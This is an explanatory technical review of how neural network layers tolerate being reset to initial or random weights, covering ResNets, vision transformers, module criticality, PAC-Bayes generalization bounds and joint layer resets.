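A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them with attention and small fully connected networks, each with a skip connection around it. Mason-Williams and colleagues compared a publicly available vision transformer with a ResNet-34, both trained on ImageNet, by re-randomizing each layer ten times. For many of the vision transformer's layers, this reduced accuracy only slightly from 79.1 percent. The ResNet-34, which started at 73.3 percent, was much less robust, and many resets left its accuracy close to chance. Many GPT-2 layers also tolerated re-randomization.

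The comparison suggests that the architecture matters, but the two image models also differ in size and training. The vision transformer has 86.6 million weights and the ResNet-34 has 21.8 million, and in other experiments larger networks had more robust layers. A standard ResNet-34 also has a batch normalization layer after each convolution, which probably makes it more sensitive to new weights. The main networks of Zhang and colleagues had no batch normalization, which may explain why their residual blocks were robust while the ResNet-34 was fragile.

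*Pre-PEFT Probing* (2026) describes adding noise to the vision transformers in two models that handle both images and text. Robustness did not rise or fall steadily with depth, and in the smaller model several middle layers were consistently more fragile than their neighbors. Unlike a reset, noise leaves the trained weights partly in place, but the result is a reason not to expect vision transformers to follow the simple bottom-to-top order of a VGG network.

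The second study, *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026), compares two vision transformers with the same architecture but different training recipes. DeiT-Base could lose roughly twice as many layers as ViT-Base before its accuracy collapsed. The study removed layers instead of resetting them, but the difference still suggests that training strongly influences which layers a network can spare.

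### Fifty ways to train the same network

Gavrikov and colleagues tested the influence of training directly. They collected 50 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. One followed the original recipe of He and colleagues, 15 were trained adversarially, 18 with various kinds of data augmentation, 6 with self-supervised learning and 10 with modern recipes that combine many small improvements.

They re-randomized one convolutional or fully connected layer at a time, drawing the new weights from the starting distribution that each model's training had used. Instead of the drop in accuracy, they measured how far the reset changed the network's output probabilities. If $p_i$ is the list of class probabilities that the trained network gives for image $i$, and $q_i$ is the list it gives after the reset, the criticality of the layer is the average cosine distance over $N$ images:

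$$C = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( 1 - \frac{p_i \cdot q_i}{\|p_i\| \, \|q_i\|} \right).$$

A criticality of 0 percent means the reset left the probabilities in the same proportions, and values near 100 percent mean it changed them almost completely. Gavrikov and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet images and averaged the results over three random draws for each layer. This measure needs no labels and can detect changes that don't show up in test error.

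No layer was robust in all 50 models. Even a 3×3 convolution in the third stage with an average criticality of 36 percent reached 95 percent in a model trained with PixMix, an augmentation method that mixes training photographs with abstract patterns. The network's first convolution, the downsampling layer of the first stage and the final classification layer were critical in every model. The final layer also failed under re-randomization in the networks of Zhang and colleagues. The first convolution in each stage was usually critical too, with more exceptions in the later stages. Apart from the network's first layer, 1×1 convolutions, which mix channels at a single position, tended to be more critical than 3×3 convolutions, which also combine neighboring positions.

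The effect of training was different for each family of methods.

**Adversarial training** trains a network on adversarial examples, with a limit on how much each image may be altered. Average criticality rose with this limit, mostly because of layers in the first two stages. The third stage changed slightly, and the fourth hardly changed or became less critical. Gavrikov and colleagues take this as a sign that resisting stronger attacks uses more of the network's capacity.

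**Data augmentation**, which trains a network on modified copies of its images, usually had a weaker effect. It raised the criticality of a few of the deepest layers, which Gavrikov and colleagues tentatively link to the networks relying more on shapes and less on textures. The PixMix models were the exception, with the highest average criticality of all and no robust layers.

**Self-supervised learning** trains most of the network on images without labels and uses labels only to fit the final layer. Models trained with three such methods (DINO, MoCo v3 and SwAV) had many robust layers in the last three stages and slightly more critical layers near the input. A fourth method, SimCLRv2, produced a network with no robust layers, so learning without labels does not by itself produce this pattern.

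**Modern training recipes** had a similar effect to the first three self-supervised methods, making the first two residual blocks more critical and deeper layers less so. These models reached up to 80.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet, up from 76.2 percent with the original recipe, so a network can become more accurate while relying less on the training of its deeper layers.

In Gavrikov and colleagues' detailed results, models trained with adversarial training, self-supervised learning and modern recipes all rely more on early layers. They differ mainly in the second and third stages, where adversarial training tends to make layers more critical and self-supervised learning often leaves them robust. In their abstract, Gavrikov and colleagues describe the differences more simply, with the trend under adversarial training as the opposite of the trend under the other two.

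### How far the differences can be trusted

The random draw of weights makes a large difference for some layers. Gavrikov and colleagues report a standard error of up to 45 percent on a few layers in certain models. This is probably a standard deviation, because the standard error of three measurements between 0 and 100 percent can be at most 33 percent, reached when two are at one extreme and the third is at the other. If so, resetting some layers would do almost no harm with one set of random weights and severe harm with another, and three draws would be too few to estimate the average effect reliably.

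The three draws also repeat only the reset, not the training. Most recipes have only one trained model in the collection, so an unusual training run might partly explain the contrast between 36 and 95 percent for one convolution. The five runs of each Conformer show that smaller models do vary in this way between training runs. Patterns that hold across a whole family of models are more reliable. For example, average criticality rises with the attack limit across adversarially trained models, which would be hard to explain by chance.

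It is hard to tell from the study which part of a training recipe affects how critical each layer is, because the modern recipes change the augmentation, the length of training and other settings together, and the self-supervised models differ from the baseline in more than their use of labels.

### Batch normalization

Most practical ResNets use batch normalization. When Zhang and colleagues added it and weight decay to VGG16 and ResNet-50 networks, the contrast between robust and critical layers was still pronounced. The networks also became much more accurate, with ResNet-50's error on CIFAR10 falling from 8.4 to 5.0 percent. Robust layers are therefore not limited to poorly trained networks.

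Zhou and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion about batch normalization. In the largest Conformer, it made the layers less robust to resets than group normalization did, an alternative that computes its statistics separately for each input. They present this as confirming earlier work and say that Zhang and colleagues omitted batch normalization because it disrupts robust layers. Zhang and colleagues gave a different reason in 2019, which was to limit the influences on the weights.

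The way the two methods work suggests why they differ. At test time, batch normalization does not use the statistics of the current inputs. It subtracts a stored mean $\mu$ and divides by a stored standard deviation $\sigma$, both of which it collected during training:

$$z \mapsto \gamma \, \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained weights. Suppose the signals from a trained convolution have a standard deviation of 4, and after a reset their standard deviation is 1. Batch normalization still divides by 4, so the next layer receives signals with a quarter of the usual spread. Group normalization would measure the new spread and divide by 1. It can't restore the lost training, but it does keep the signals at a normal size.

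This matters for the 50 ResNet-50s because Gavrikov and colleagues left the trained batch normalization layers unchanged, to avoid problems with signals passing through the network. A convolution with new random weights then feeds a normalization layer whose statistics were computed with the old weights. Some of the criticality they measured may come from this mismatch in scale rather than from losing what the convolution had learned. Recomputing the statistics after each reset would show how much of it does. Chatterji and colleagues avoided the problem by training their ResNets without batch normalization.

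Normalization can also make it more harmful to return a layer to its weights after one epoch (checkpoint 1) than to its initial weights (checkpoint 0), even though the layer has learned something in that epoch. Zhang and colleagues found this for many layers in ResNet-50s with batch normalization and weight decay. On CIFAR10, they also found that some layers were much further from their starting values after one epoch than at the end of training.

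Suppose a layer is at distance 10 from its start after the first epoch and at distance 3 when training ends. Rewinding it to checkpoint 0 moves it by 3, while rewinding it to checkpoint 1 moves it by at least $10 - 3 = 7$, whatever the directions of the two changes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that aggressive early learning makes large changes to the weights or the stored statistics, and that the network gradually settles into a more balanced state later, when it classifies most training examples correctly. This explanation is less certain on ImageNet, where checkpoint 1 can also be worse than checkpoint 0 but the connection with distance is unclear.

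### Two groups or a scale?

Studies disagree about whether layers fall into two groups or along a scale, at least partly because their methods differ. Zhang and colleagues, who saw two groups, mostly reset whole blocks to their starting values and counted errors. Gavrikov and colleagues saw a scale when they reset single layers to new random values and compared probabilities.

Probabilities can change a good deal while the top answer stays the same. If a network was certain of one class and a reset splits its confidence almost evenly between that class and one rival, with the original class still slightly ahead, the cosine distance is about 29 percent but the error count doesn't change. Layers that are robust by error count will therefore tend to be classified as intermediate under a measure based on probabilities.

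Averaging can have the same effect. If resetting a layer does no harm with two random draws but ruins the network with the third, the layer's average criticality is about 33 percent, even though no single reset gave an intermediate result. The same applies to averages over the 50 models, so the 36 percent average for the convolution in the third stage does not mean that it was mildly critical in a typical model.

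Even so, the results of Mason-Williams and colleagues on fully connected networks suggest that the scale is not just a product of the method. When they reset single layers to their starting values, accuracy still fell by an average of 1.4 to 39.9 points, depending on the layer. They describe every layer except the first as robust to re-initialization, but resetting the final layer lowers accuracy by 7 points, which roughly triples the error from 3 to 10 percent.

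The order of the layers also depends on the measure. The fourth hidden layer is the most robust to re-initialization when measured by accuracy, but the second is the most robust when measured by the Jensen–Shannon distance between the output probabilities before and after the reset. Resetting the second layer nevertheless lowers accuracy more than four times as much as resetting the fourth. The number of critical layers depends on the cutoff. On average, these networks have one critical layer out of six if the cutoff is a loss of 10 points of accuracy, and three if it is 5 points.

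## Measuring how critical a layer is

Resetting a layer measures how much the network's performance drops when that layer returns to its starting weights. It does not show how far back the layer could have moved before the network began to fail, or which property of the layer explains the drop. Chatterji and colleagues proposed module criticality, which combines how far a module can move back towards its starting weights with how much random noise it tolerates there. They add up the scores of all the modules in a network to predict how well it generalizes. This total ranked nine networks better than older measures did, but for four networks that differed only in width, its ranking on CIFAR10 was exactly reversed.

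### Distance from the starting weights

The simplest possible predictor of a layer's criticality is the distance between its initial and trained weights. Zhang and colleagues report that robust layers often change little during training, but they found no obvious relation between this distance and robustness in FCN 3×256.

Larger networks gave mixed results. In a VGG16 that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR10, the typical change per weight matched the reset results, since the robust upper layers had moved less than the critical lower ones. The largest change in any single weight did not match, because it was large even in robust upper layers. In a ResNet-50 trained without batch normalization or weight decay, the critical layers had moved only slightly further than the robust ones. When it was trained with both, the relation was unclear.

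Layer size may explain why the two distances disagree in VGG16. The first convolutional layer has about 1,700 weights, while the last ones have about 2.4 million each. The largest of 2.4 million changes will usually exceed the largest of 1,700, even if the typical change is the same.

The typical change per weight has the opposite problem, because it ignores how many weights moved. A layer whose 2.4 million weights each change by about 0.01 moves a total distance of about 15, while a layer whose 1,700 weights each change by about 0.1 moves about 4. A reset undoes the whole distance, so the upper layers of the VGG16 might have moved further in total than the lower ones and still be more robust.

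Rescaling a network's weights also shows that distance alone cannot determine criticality. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by 10 multiplies its output by 10. If we multiply one layer's initial and trained weights and offsets by 10 in a network without normalization, and divide the next layer's weights by 10, the network gives the same outputs as before. Resetting the first of these layers does exactly as much harm as before, but its distance from the start is now ten times as large.

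### Other measures that fail

Chatterji and colleagues looked for a difference between critical and non-critical modules in a ResNet-18. They first compared the spectrum of each module's weight matrix, the set of factors by which the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. The spectra of a critical and a non-critical module looked similar throughout training. They then computed the operator norm of each module's change during training, the largest factor by which that change can stretch any input. This norm did not distinguish the two kinds of module either.

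A layer's spectrum does not capture how information is distributed across its output units, which the next layer depends on. Rotating the outputs, so that each unit's value becomes a mixture of the old values, leaves the spectrum unchanged. But the next layer was trained on the original units, so its weights no longer match its inputs.

The researchers also compared the trained network's activations before and after a reset, using a similarity index called CKA. Resetting a non-critical module left the activations similar, while resetting a critical one made the similarity decline gradually. Unlike the other measures, CKA distinguishes critical modules from non-critical ones, but it can only be computed after the reset, so it can't predict the damage.

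Distance, spectrum and operator norm depend only on a layer's weights, but the effect of changing those weights also depends on the other layers and the data. A better measure therefore requires running the network on examples.

### Moving a module part of the way back

Chatterji and colleagues therefore replaced the all-or-nothing reset with a gradual one. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change that training made to module $i$, so that the trained weights are $\theta_i^0 + \Delta_i$. The points on the straight line between the starting and trained weights are

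$$\theta_i(\alpha) = \theta_i^0 + \alpha \Delta_i, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the module has its trained weights, at $\alpha = 0$ it has its initial weights, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ its weights are halfway between the two. In a ResNet-18, Chatterji and colleagues reduced $\alpha$ from 1 to 0 for a critical module, a non-critical module, and all the modules together. Training error, test error and training loss rose monotonically in each case.

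*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) measures criticality along both the straight line and the route that the weights actually took during training.

Next, at a given point on the line, the researchers added random noise to every weight in the module, drawing each amount independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The largest $\sigma$ at which the network still classifies well indicates how far the module's weights can move from that point without ruining the network.

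Chatterji and colleagues picture the region of low loss as a valley that runs from a module's trained weights towards its initial weights, with a ball rolling along it. If the module is not critical, a large ball can roll nearly all the way to the initial weights. If it is critical, the valley becomes too narrow for the ball or starts to rise before the ball gets close.

### Module criticality

The definition turns this picture into a number. Let $\hat{E}$ be the training error of the network when module $i$ has the weights in brackets and all other modules keep their trained weights. The criticality of module $i$ is

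$$\mu_i = \min_{\alpha, \sigma} \left\{ \frac{\alpha^2 \, \|\Delta_i\|^2}{\sigma^2} \; : \; \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[ \hat{E}\big(\theta_i(\alpha) + u\big) \right] \le \varepsilon \right\},$$

where $u$ is the noise, $\mathbb{E}_u$ is the average over many draws of it, and $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ can each be at most 1. The condition after the colon allows only those combinations of $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ that keep the average training error at or below the limit $\varepsilon$, which Chatterji and colleagues set to 10 percent when they compared architectures. Among the allowed combinations, the definition takes the one with the lowest score. Network criticality is the sum of $\mu_i$ over all modules.

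Suppose training moved two modules equally far, with a squared distance of 100. The first can go back until $\alpha = 0.1$ and tolerates noise of $\sigma = 0.05$ there, and the second can go back only to $\alpha = 0.8$ and tolerates $\sigma = 0.02$. If these are the best combinations for each module, their scores are

$$\frac{0.1^2 \times 100}{0.05^2} = 400 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.8^2 \times 100}{0.02^2} = 160{,}000.$$

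The second module is 400 times as critical as the first, although both are the same distance from their initial weights. A factor of 64 comes from how far each module can be moved back toward those weights, and a factor of 6.25 from how much noise each can tolerate.

The best combination can be farther from the start if the valley is wider there. For example, if a module with the same squared distance tolerates $\sigma = 0.02$ at $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ at $\alpha = 0.4$, its scores at those points are 2,500 and 1,600, so the second combination gives the lower score.

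A module scores exactly 0 if completely resetting it leaves the training error safely below $\varepsilon$, because $\alpha = 0$ makes the numerator zero whatever the noise. The measure therefore does not distinguish between degrees of robustness among these modules. In a network where most modules are robust, a few critical ones account for nearly all of the total.

Dividing by $\sigma^2$ also solves the scaling problem. In the example with a layer multiplied by 10, the squared distance grows by a factor of 100, but the layer tolerates ten times as much noise, so $\sigma^2$ also grows by a factor of 100. As long as $\sigma$ stays below its upper limit of 1, the score stays the same, just as the harm from a reset does.

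### Why a low score might mean better generalization

A module that can return to its random starting weights doesn't need anything it learned from the training set, so it cannot be where the network memorized its examples. If most modules can move most of the way back to their starting weights, the network depends on less information from the training examples and should perform about as well on new examples as on those. Zhang and colleagues reached a related conclusion with a generalization bound that counts fewer weights. Chatterji and colleagues used a PAC-Bayes bound, which uses distances and noise instead of a count.

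A PAC-Bayes bound limits the test error of a randomized network, whose weights come from a probability distribution. The argument has four steps:

1. Before seeing any data, choose a distribution over weights, called the prior. Chatterji and colleagues center it on the starting weights, which is allowed because those are random and independent of the training set.
2. After training, choose another distribution, called the posterior. They center it on the interpolated weights $\theta_i(\alpha_i)$, with noise $\sigma_i$ around them.
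3. Calculate how far the posterior has departed from the prior, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A large divergence means that the choice of posterior used a lot of information from the training data.
4. Add a penalty based on this divergence to the posterior's average training error. The result is an upper limit on its average test error.

If the prior and the posterior are both normal distributions with the same spread $\sigma_i$, the divergence for module $i$ is

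$$\mathrm{KL}_i = \frac{\alpha_i^2 \, \|\Delta_i\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2},$$

which is half the quantity that module criticality minimizes. The two modules in the example above would contribute 200 and 80,000. Moving a module back towards the start lowers the cost because its weights are closer to the center of the prior. More noise lowers it because the posterior no longer has to specify the weights so precisely.

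One complication is that the spread of the prior also has to be fixed before seeing the data, while the best $\sigma_i$ depends on the trained network. Chatterji and colleagues fix a long list of possible spreads in advance and make the guarantee hold for all of them at once, at the price of a small extra term $c$. With $m$ training examples and $k_i$ weights in module $i$, their theorem is that

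$$E_{\text{test}} \le E_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{4}\sum_i k_i \log\!\left(1 + \frac{\alpha_i^2 \|\Delta_i\|^2}{k_i \sigma_i^2}\right) + \log\frac{m}{\delta} + c}{m-1}}$$

for at least a fraction $1 - \delta$ of all random draws of the training set. Both errors here are averages over the noise. Because $\log(1+x)$ is never more than $x$, the sum in the formula is at most $\sum_i \alpha_i^2\|\Delta_i\|^2/\sigma_i^2$, the same expression that appears in network criticality.

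### What the bound leaves open

The theorem applies to a perturbed version of the trained network, with every module moved part of the way back to its initial weights and noise added to all the weights. To extend it to the trained network itself, which is the one people use, Chatterji and colleagues conjecture that this perturbation almost never improves test error. If so, any upper bound on the perturbed network's test error also holds for the trained network.

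The conjecture is plausible, and the steady rise in test error along the line in ResNet-18 supports it but does not prove it. It seems least likely to hold for a network that has memorized many wrong labels, since undoing some of its training might remove more memorized mistakes than useful knowledge.

With the conjecture, the theorem leads to a limit for the trained network,

$$E_{\text{test}} \le \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{4}\mu' + \log\frac{m}{\delta} + c}{m-1}},$$

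where $\mu'$ resembles network criticality but perturbs all the modules at the same time. Network criticality perturbs them one by one, which makes the search for the best $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ much easier.

The limit is too high to be useful as a guarantee. Among the nine networks that Chatterji and colleagues compared on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images, the lowest network criticality was about 170,000. Using that value for $\mu'$ and ignoring the two smaller terms gives

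$$0.1 + \sqrt{\frac{170{,}000 / 4}{49{,}999}} \approx 0.1 + 0.92 = 1.02.$$

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the formula gives no useful limit here. The calculation uses the sum of the separate scores instead of the joint minimum $\mu'$. The joint minimum is probably larger, because perturbing every module at once usually does more harm than perturbing one. For an extra-narrow ResNet-18 with a score of 100,000, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.81. This is still very loose, because that network's test error was only about 6 percentage points above its training error.

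Chatterji and colleagues also derive a version of the bound that calculates a safe noise level from the norms of the layers instead of from noise experiments. This makes it easier to see what the bound depends on. However, the formula multiplies the norms of many layers, so in a deep network the safe noise level can become very small and the bound very large. They acknowledge that bounds of this type are numerically much looser.

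### Ranking nine networks

A bound that is far too high can still be useful if it is higher for networks that generalize worse. To test whether theirs is, Chatterji and colleagues trained nine networks on CIFAR10 and on CIFAR100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They stopped training each network when its training loss fell below a fixed level, so that all nine fitted the training data about equally well. The nine include a DenseNet, whose layers receive the outputs of several earlier layers, and two very wide fully connected networks. In the table, the gap is test error minus training error, in percentage points, and the criticality scores are in millions.

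| Network | CIFAR10 gap | CIFAR10 criticality | CIFAR100 gap | CIFAR100 criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.6 | 0.22 | 30.6 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.3 | 0.17 | 29.3 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.6 | 0.18 | 31.1 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 6.4 | 0.63 | 25.5 | 1.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.8 | 0.41 | 35.3 | 2.6 |
| VGG11 | 8.5 | 0.28 | 43.5 | 0.24 |
| VGG16 | 7.5 | 0.27 | 32.7 | 4.6 |
| Fully connected I | 29.8 | 5.7 | 57.6 | 12 |
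| Fully connected II | 26.5 | 6.2 | 53.2 | 23 |

They compared the order of the scores with the order of the gaps using Kendall's τ. This counts the pairs of networks that the two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs that they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Network criticality scored 0.55 on both collections. Nine networks make 36 pairs, so this score means that the measure ordered 28 pairs correctly and 8 incorrectly. The next-best measures on CIFAR10 were an ordinary PAC-Bayes measure, at 0.42, and the squared distance from the starting weights, at 0.38. On CIFAR100 the next best was distance, at 0.33. Products of the layers' norms scored below zero on both collections, so they tended to rank networks that generalized better as worse.

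The comparison with the PAC-Bayes measure is the most informative because that measure is the same sum with $\alpha$ fixed at 1. It reflects how much noise each module tolerates around its trained weights but does not allow the module to move back towards its initial weights. Allowing that movement raised τ from 0.42 to 0.55 on CIFAR10 and from 0.22 to 0.55 on CIFAR100, so how far modules can move back seems to provide information that noise tolerance alone does not.

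Much of the agreement, however, comes from the fully connected networks. They generalize far worse than the other seven and have far higher scores, which puts 14 of the 36 pairs in the right order at once. They were also the only networks in the set with batch normalization. Without them, the published scores give much lower values of τ:

| Measure | Nine networks, CIFAR10 | Nine networks, CIFAR100 | Seven networks, CIFAR10 | Seven networks, CIFAR100 |
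|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network criticality | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Distance from start | 0.38 | 0.33 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Network criticality still scores higher, but a random ranking of seven networks scores 0.33 or more about 19 percent of the time. A random ranking of all nine scores 0.55 or more only about 2 percent of the time.

VGG11's score on CIFAR100 is also odd. Every other network scores higher on CIFAR100 than on CIFAR10, usually several times higher, but VGG11 scores slightly lower. It therefore ranks best of the nine on CIFAR100 by this measure, although only the fully connected networks have a larger gap. If its true score were 2.4 million rather than 0.24 million, τ would be 0.78. The published τ of 0.55 matches the lower figure, so any mistake occurred before τ was calculated.

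### Wrong labels and wider layers

As a simpler check, Chatterji and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on the correct CIFAR10 labels and another with 20 percent of the labels randomly changed. The first had an error of 4.6 percent and the second 35 percent, and network criticality was lower for the first, as expected. But they trained the second network without weight decay or random flipping and cropping of the images, so its higher criticality may come partly from these differences.

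Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) object to such comparisons more generally in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, which shares an author with the criticality paper. Adding random labels changes the dataset artificially, so a measure that passes the test might still fail on networks trained in practice.

Chatterji and colleagues also ran a harder test. They trained four versions of ResNet-18 that differed only in width, each with twice as many channels as the one before. On CIFAR10, the gap between test and training error fell from 6.3 to 2.9 points as the networks got wider, while network criticality rose from 100,000 to 670,000. This gives network criticality a τ of −1, the worst possible value, and every other measure they tried also scored −1. On CIFAR100, network criticality and the PAC-Bayes measure scored −0.66, and the others scored −0.33.

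The way the measure treats noise may be partly responsible. Each unit sums its weighted inputs, so if it has twice as many inputs of the same typical size, noise with the same $\sigma$ on every weight adds twice as much variance to the sum. A module twice as wide may therefore tolerate only half as much $\sigma^2$. That would double its score even if training had moved its weights the same distance and they could be moved just as far back toward their initial values. In the fully connected networks of Zhang and colleagues, wider layers were usually more robust to a reset, so a network can become more tolerant of resets while its criticality score rises.

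This failure matters because it comes from the most controlled comparison in the paper. Jiang and colleagues explain why a ranking of very different networks can mislead. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, varying seven settings such as depth, width and learning rate, and evaluated more than 40 measures. They calculate that a hypothetical measure that depends only on a network's depth, and ranks equally deep networks at random, would reach a τ of 0.362 across their networks. This is close to the values for distance from the start among the nine networks. When they compare networks that differ in one setting at a time and average the results over all seven settings, the same measure scores only 0.11.

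They also warn against relying on a single setting, since a change in width could affect both the measure and generalization even if the two aren't directly linked. The four ResNet-18s therefore show only that low criticality is not enough to identify the better network, not that high criticality helps a network generalize.

### Related measures

Other studies support the part of the measure that deals with noise. Jiang and colleagues found that sharpness measures, including PAC-Bayes measures, predicted generalization best overall. Sharpness is how quickly performance falls when the weights change. Many norm-based measures did poorly, and some correlated with generalization in the wrong direction. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) reports a similar result for medical images. A PAC-Bayes flatness measure had the best overall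 correlation with generalization, and measures based on the Frobenius norm, the ordinary length of a layer's weight vector, were the least reliable.

Whether it helps to move modules back towards the start is less certain. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *How does Weight Correlation Affect the Generalisation Ability of Deep Neural Networks?*, keep every module at its trained weights and improve the PAC-Bayes measure in another way. The standard version assumes independent noise on each weight. Jin and colleagues argue that after training, the weights of different units in a layer are no longer independent, and they measure this with the average cosine similarity between the units' weight vectors. For layer $\ell$, the cost becomes

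$$\mathrm{KL}_\ell = \frac{\|\Delta_\ell\|^2}{2\sigma_\ell^2} + g(\rho_\ell),$$

where $\rho_\ell$ is the average similarity and $g$ rises as $\rho_\ell$ rises. A layer whose units have similar weights therefore counts as more complex than one whose units differ.

Jin and colleagues report that their measure ranked a set of networks by generalization error more accurately than existing measures, and they present this as an improvement on Chatterji and colleagues' results. Their measure also takes little computation. If the result holds up, a measure can predict generalization well without testing how far each module can be moved back toward its initial weights, though it might still be poor at predicting which layers tolerate a reset.

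### Criticality and accuracy in 50 ResNet-50s

Gavrikov and colleagues collected a larger set of networks with the same architecture, 50 ResNet-50s. For each network, they averaged the criticality of all its layers and compared the average with the network's accuracy on ImageNet. Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and ranges from −1 to 1 like Kendall's τ, was −0.46. Networks with higher average criticality therefore tended to be less accurate.

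Most of this correlation comes from the 15 adversarially trained networks. Training against stronger attacks raised average criticality and lowered accuracy on ordinary images from about 76 percent to as little as 55 percent. Jiang and colleagues warn about this situation, where one setting affects both quantities. Across the other 35 networks, the correlation shrinks to −0.17. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, would still occur about a third of the time. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that a causal connection between layer criticality and ImageNet accuracy is unlikely.

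The two studies use the word "criticality" for different quantities. Gavrikov and colleagues measure the effect of giving a layer new random weights, whereas module criticality depends on how well a module tolerates having its weights moved back towards their initial values. The first study uses its measure to predict accuracy on test images, and the second to predict the gap between training and test error.

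Chatterji and colleagues claim that networks with lower criticality generalize better. Gavrikov and colleagues report this claim in reverse, and they suggest that the PixMix networks fit the reversed version because these had the highest average criticality and were more accurate than the baseline. The correlation of −0.46 has the sign that the original claim predicts, and the PixMix networks are an exception to it. The correlation weakens to −0.17 when the adversarially trained networks are left out, so the collection gives little support to either version.

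## Resetting several layers at once

Most of the experiments so far reset one layer and kept the trained weights of all the others. When Zhang and colleagues reset several layers at once, they found that layers that are robust to being reset individually are generally not robust to being reset together.

Joint robustness is a network's tolerance of a reset that covers several layers at the same time. For a set $S$ of layers, the cost of re-initializing the whole set is

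$$C(S) = E(\theta_S^0, \, \theta_{\text{rest}}^T) - E(\theta^T),$$

where $E$ is test error. In the first term, the layers in $S$ have their starting values and the rest keep their trained ones. The single resets of the earlier sections are the case where $S$ has one member.

A network that tolerates each of two resets alone may still fail when both are made together. Suppose a network answers "yes" when a score exceeds 0.5, two branches each add 1 to the score of every input for which "yes" is correct, and resetting a branch reduces its contribution to 0. The intact network gives these inputs a score of 2. Resetting either branch lowers the score to 1, which is still above 0.5, so the answers stay correct. Resetting both lowers it to 0, and the network gets every one of these inputs wrong. Single resets cannot distinguish branches that back each other up, as these do, from branches that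 are useless.

The number of possible sets of layers grows quickly with the number of layers. A ResNet-152 has 50 residual blocks, which form about $10^{15}$ possible sets. That is far too many to test, so Zhang and colleagues tried a handful of groupings.

### Which groups survive

The researchers' simplest case was a fully connected network with five hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST. In networks this wide, any layer above the first can be reset to its initial values on its own with little harm. When the researchers reset all of those layers together, the network failed. It did slightly better when they reset two out of every three layers. They could reset every other layer, about half the total, with little harm.

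ResNets trained on CIFAR10 behaved in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues first reset every residual block except the first in each stage. ResNet-18 withstood this fairly well, but the deeper networks did not. The difference may be due less to depth than to the share of blocks reset. ResNet-18 has two blocks per stage, so every other block was reset, compared with 12 of the 16 blocks in ResNet-50 and 46 of the 50 in ResNet-152.

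Other groupings support this reading. In ResNet-50, limiting the reset to the first and last stages, which have three blocks each, helped slightly. Resetting every other block helped more, even though it resets at least as many. ResNet-152 also performed much better when the researchers reset about half its layers in an alternating pattern. The spacing of the reset layers therefore seems to matter as well as their number.

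One possible reason is that trained layers dampen disturbances from below. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, added random noise to the input of single layers in a VGG-19, with a length equal to 10 percent of the input's own length. The relative error shrank rapidly as the signal passed through the higher layers. For a linear layer with weight table $M$, $n$ inputs and a signal $x$, their analysis implies that relative noise changes by a factor of about

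$$\frac{\|M\|_F / \sqrt{n}}{\|Mx\| / \|x\|}.$$

The numerator is how much the layer stretches a typical random direction, and the denominator is how much it stretches the signal. If a trained layer stretches the signal by 3 and random directions by 1, noise that starts at 10 percent of the signal falls to about 3 percent. A random table stretches both by about the same amount, so the noise stays at about 10 percent.

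A trained layer between two reset layers could then partly clean up the signal before it reaches the next reset layer, while several random layers in a row could not. This would explain why alternating reset and trained layers works, but nobody has tested it directly. A reset also disturbs a layer's output less randomly than added noise does, and often by far more than 10 percent.

Zhang and colleagues tested small groups in a 16-block ResNet by replacing blocks with random ones at test time, never more than one per stage. Accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 89.6 percent with one block replaced to 89.1 with two and 88.2 with four. Each additional replacement lowered accuracy by a little under half a point on average, so the losses were roughly additive.

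At that rate, replacing 12 of the 16 blocks would lead to a loss of 5 to 6 points. ResNet-50 also has 16 blocks, and it did not tolerate a reset of 12. The two networks differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that adding up the losses from single blocks predicts the combined loss only when the reset blocks are few and far apart.

### Freezing and removing layers

A failed joint reset shows that the trained network depends on the changes training made to those layers as a group, but not that those layers must be trained for a network to do well. To test whether training them is necessary, Zhang and colleagues trained new networks in which the same blocks were either frozen at their random starting values or left out from the start, so that the remaining layers could adapt during training.

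The table gives test error in percent. The third column is the average error after resetting one block at a time in an ordinarily trained network. The last two columns are for networks in which the researchers froze or removed every block except the first in each stage.

| Data and network | Full network | One block reset | Blocks frozen | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet-50 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
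| CIFAR10, ResNet-101 | 8.53 | 8.87 | 9.21 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet-152 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 32.78 | 33.84 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

Freezing blocks at their random initial values throughout training raises error more than resetting one block, but Zhang and colleagues report that it raises error much less than resetting the same blocks together after ordinary training. A ResNet-152 can reach an ImageNet error of 35.75 percent with 46 of its 50 blocks frozen this way. Ordinary training evidently finds a different solution that uses those blocks, even though the network could have done fairly well without training them.

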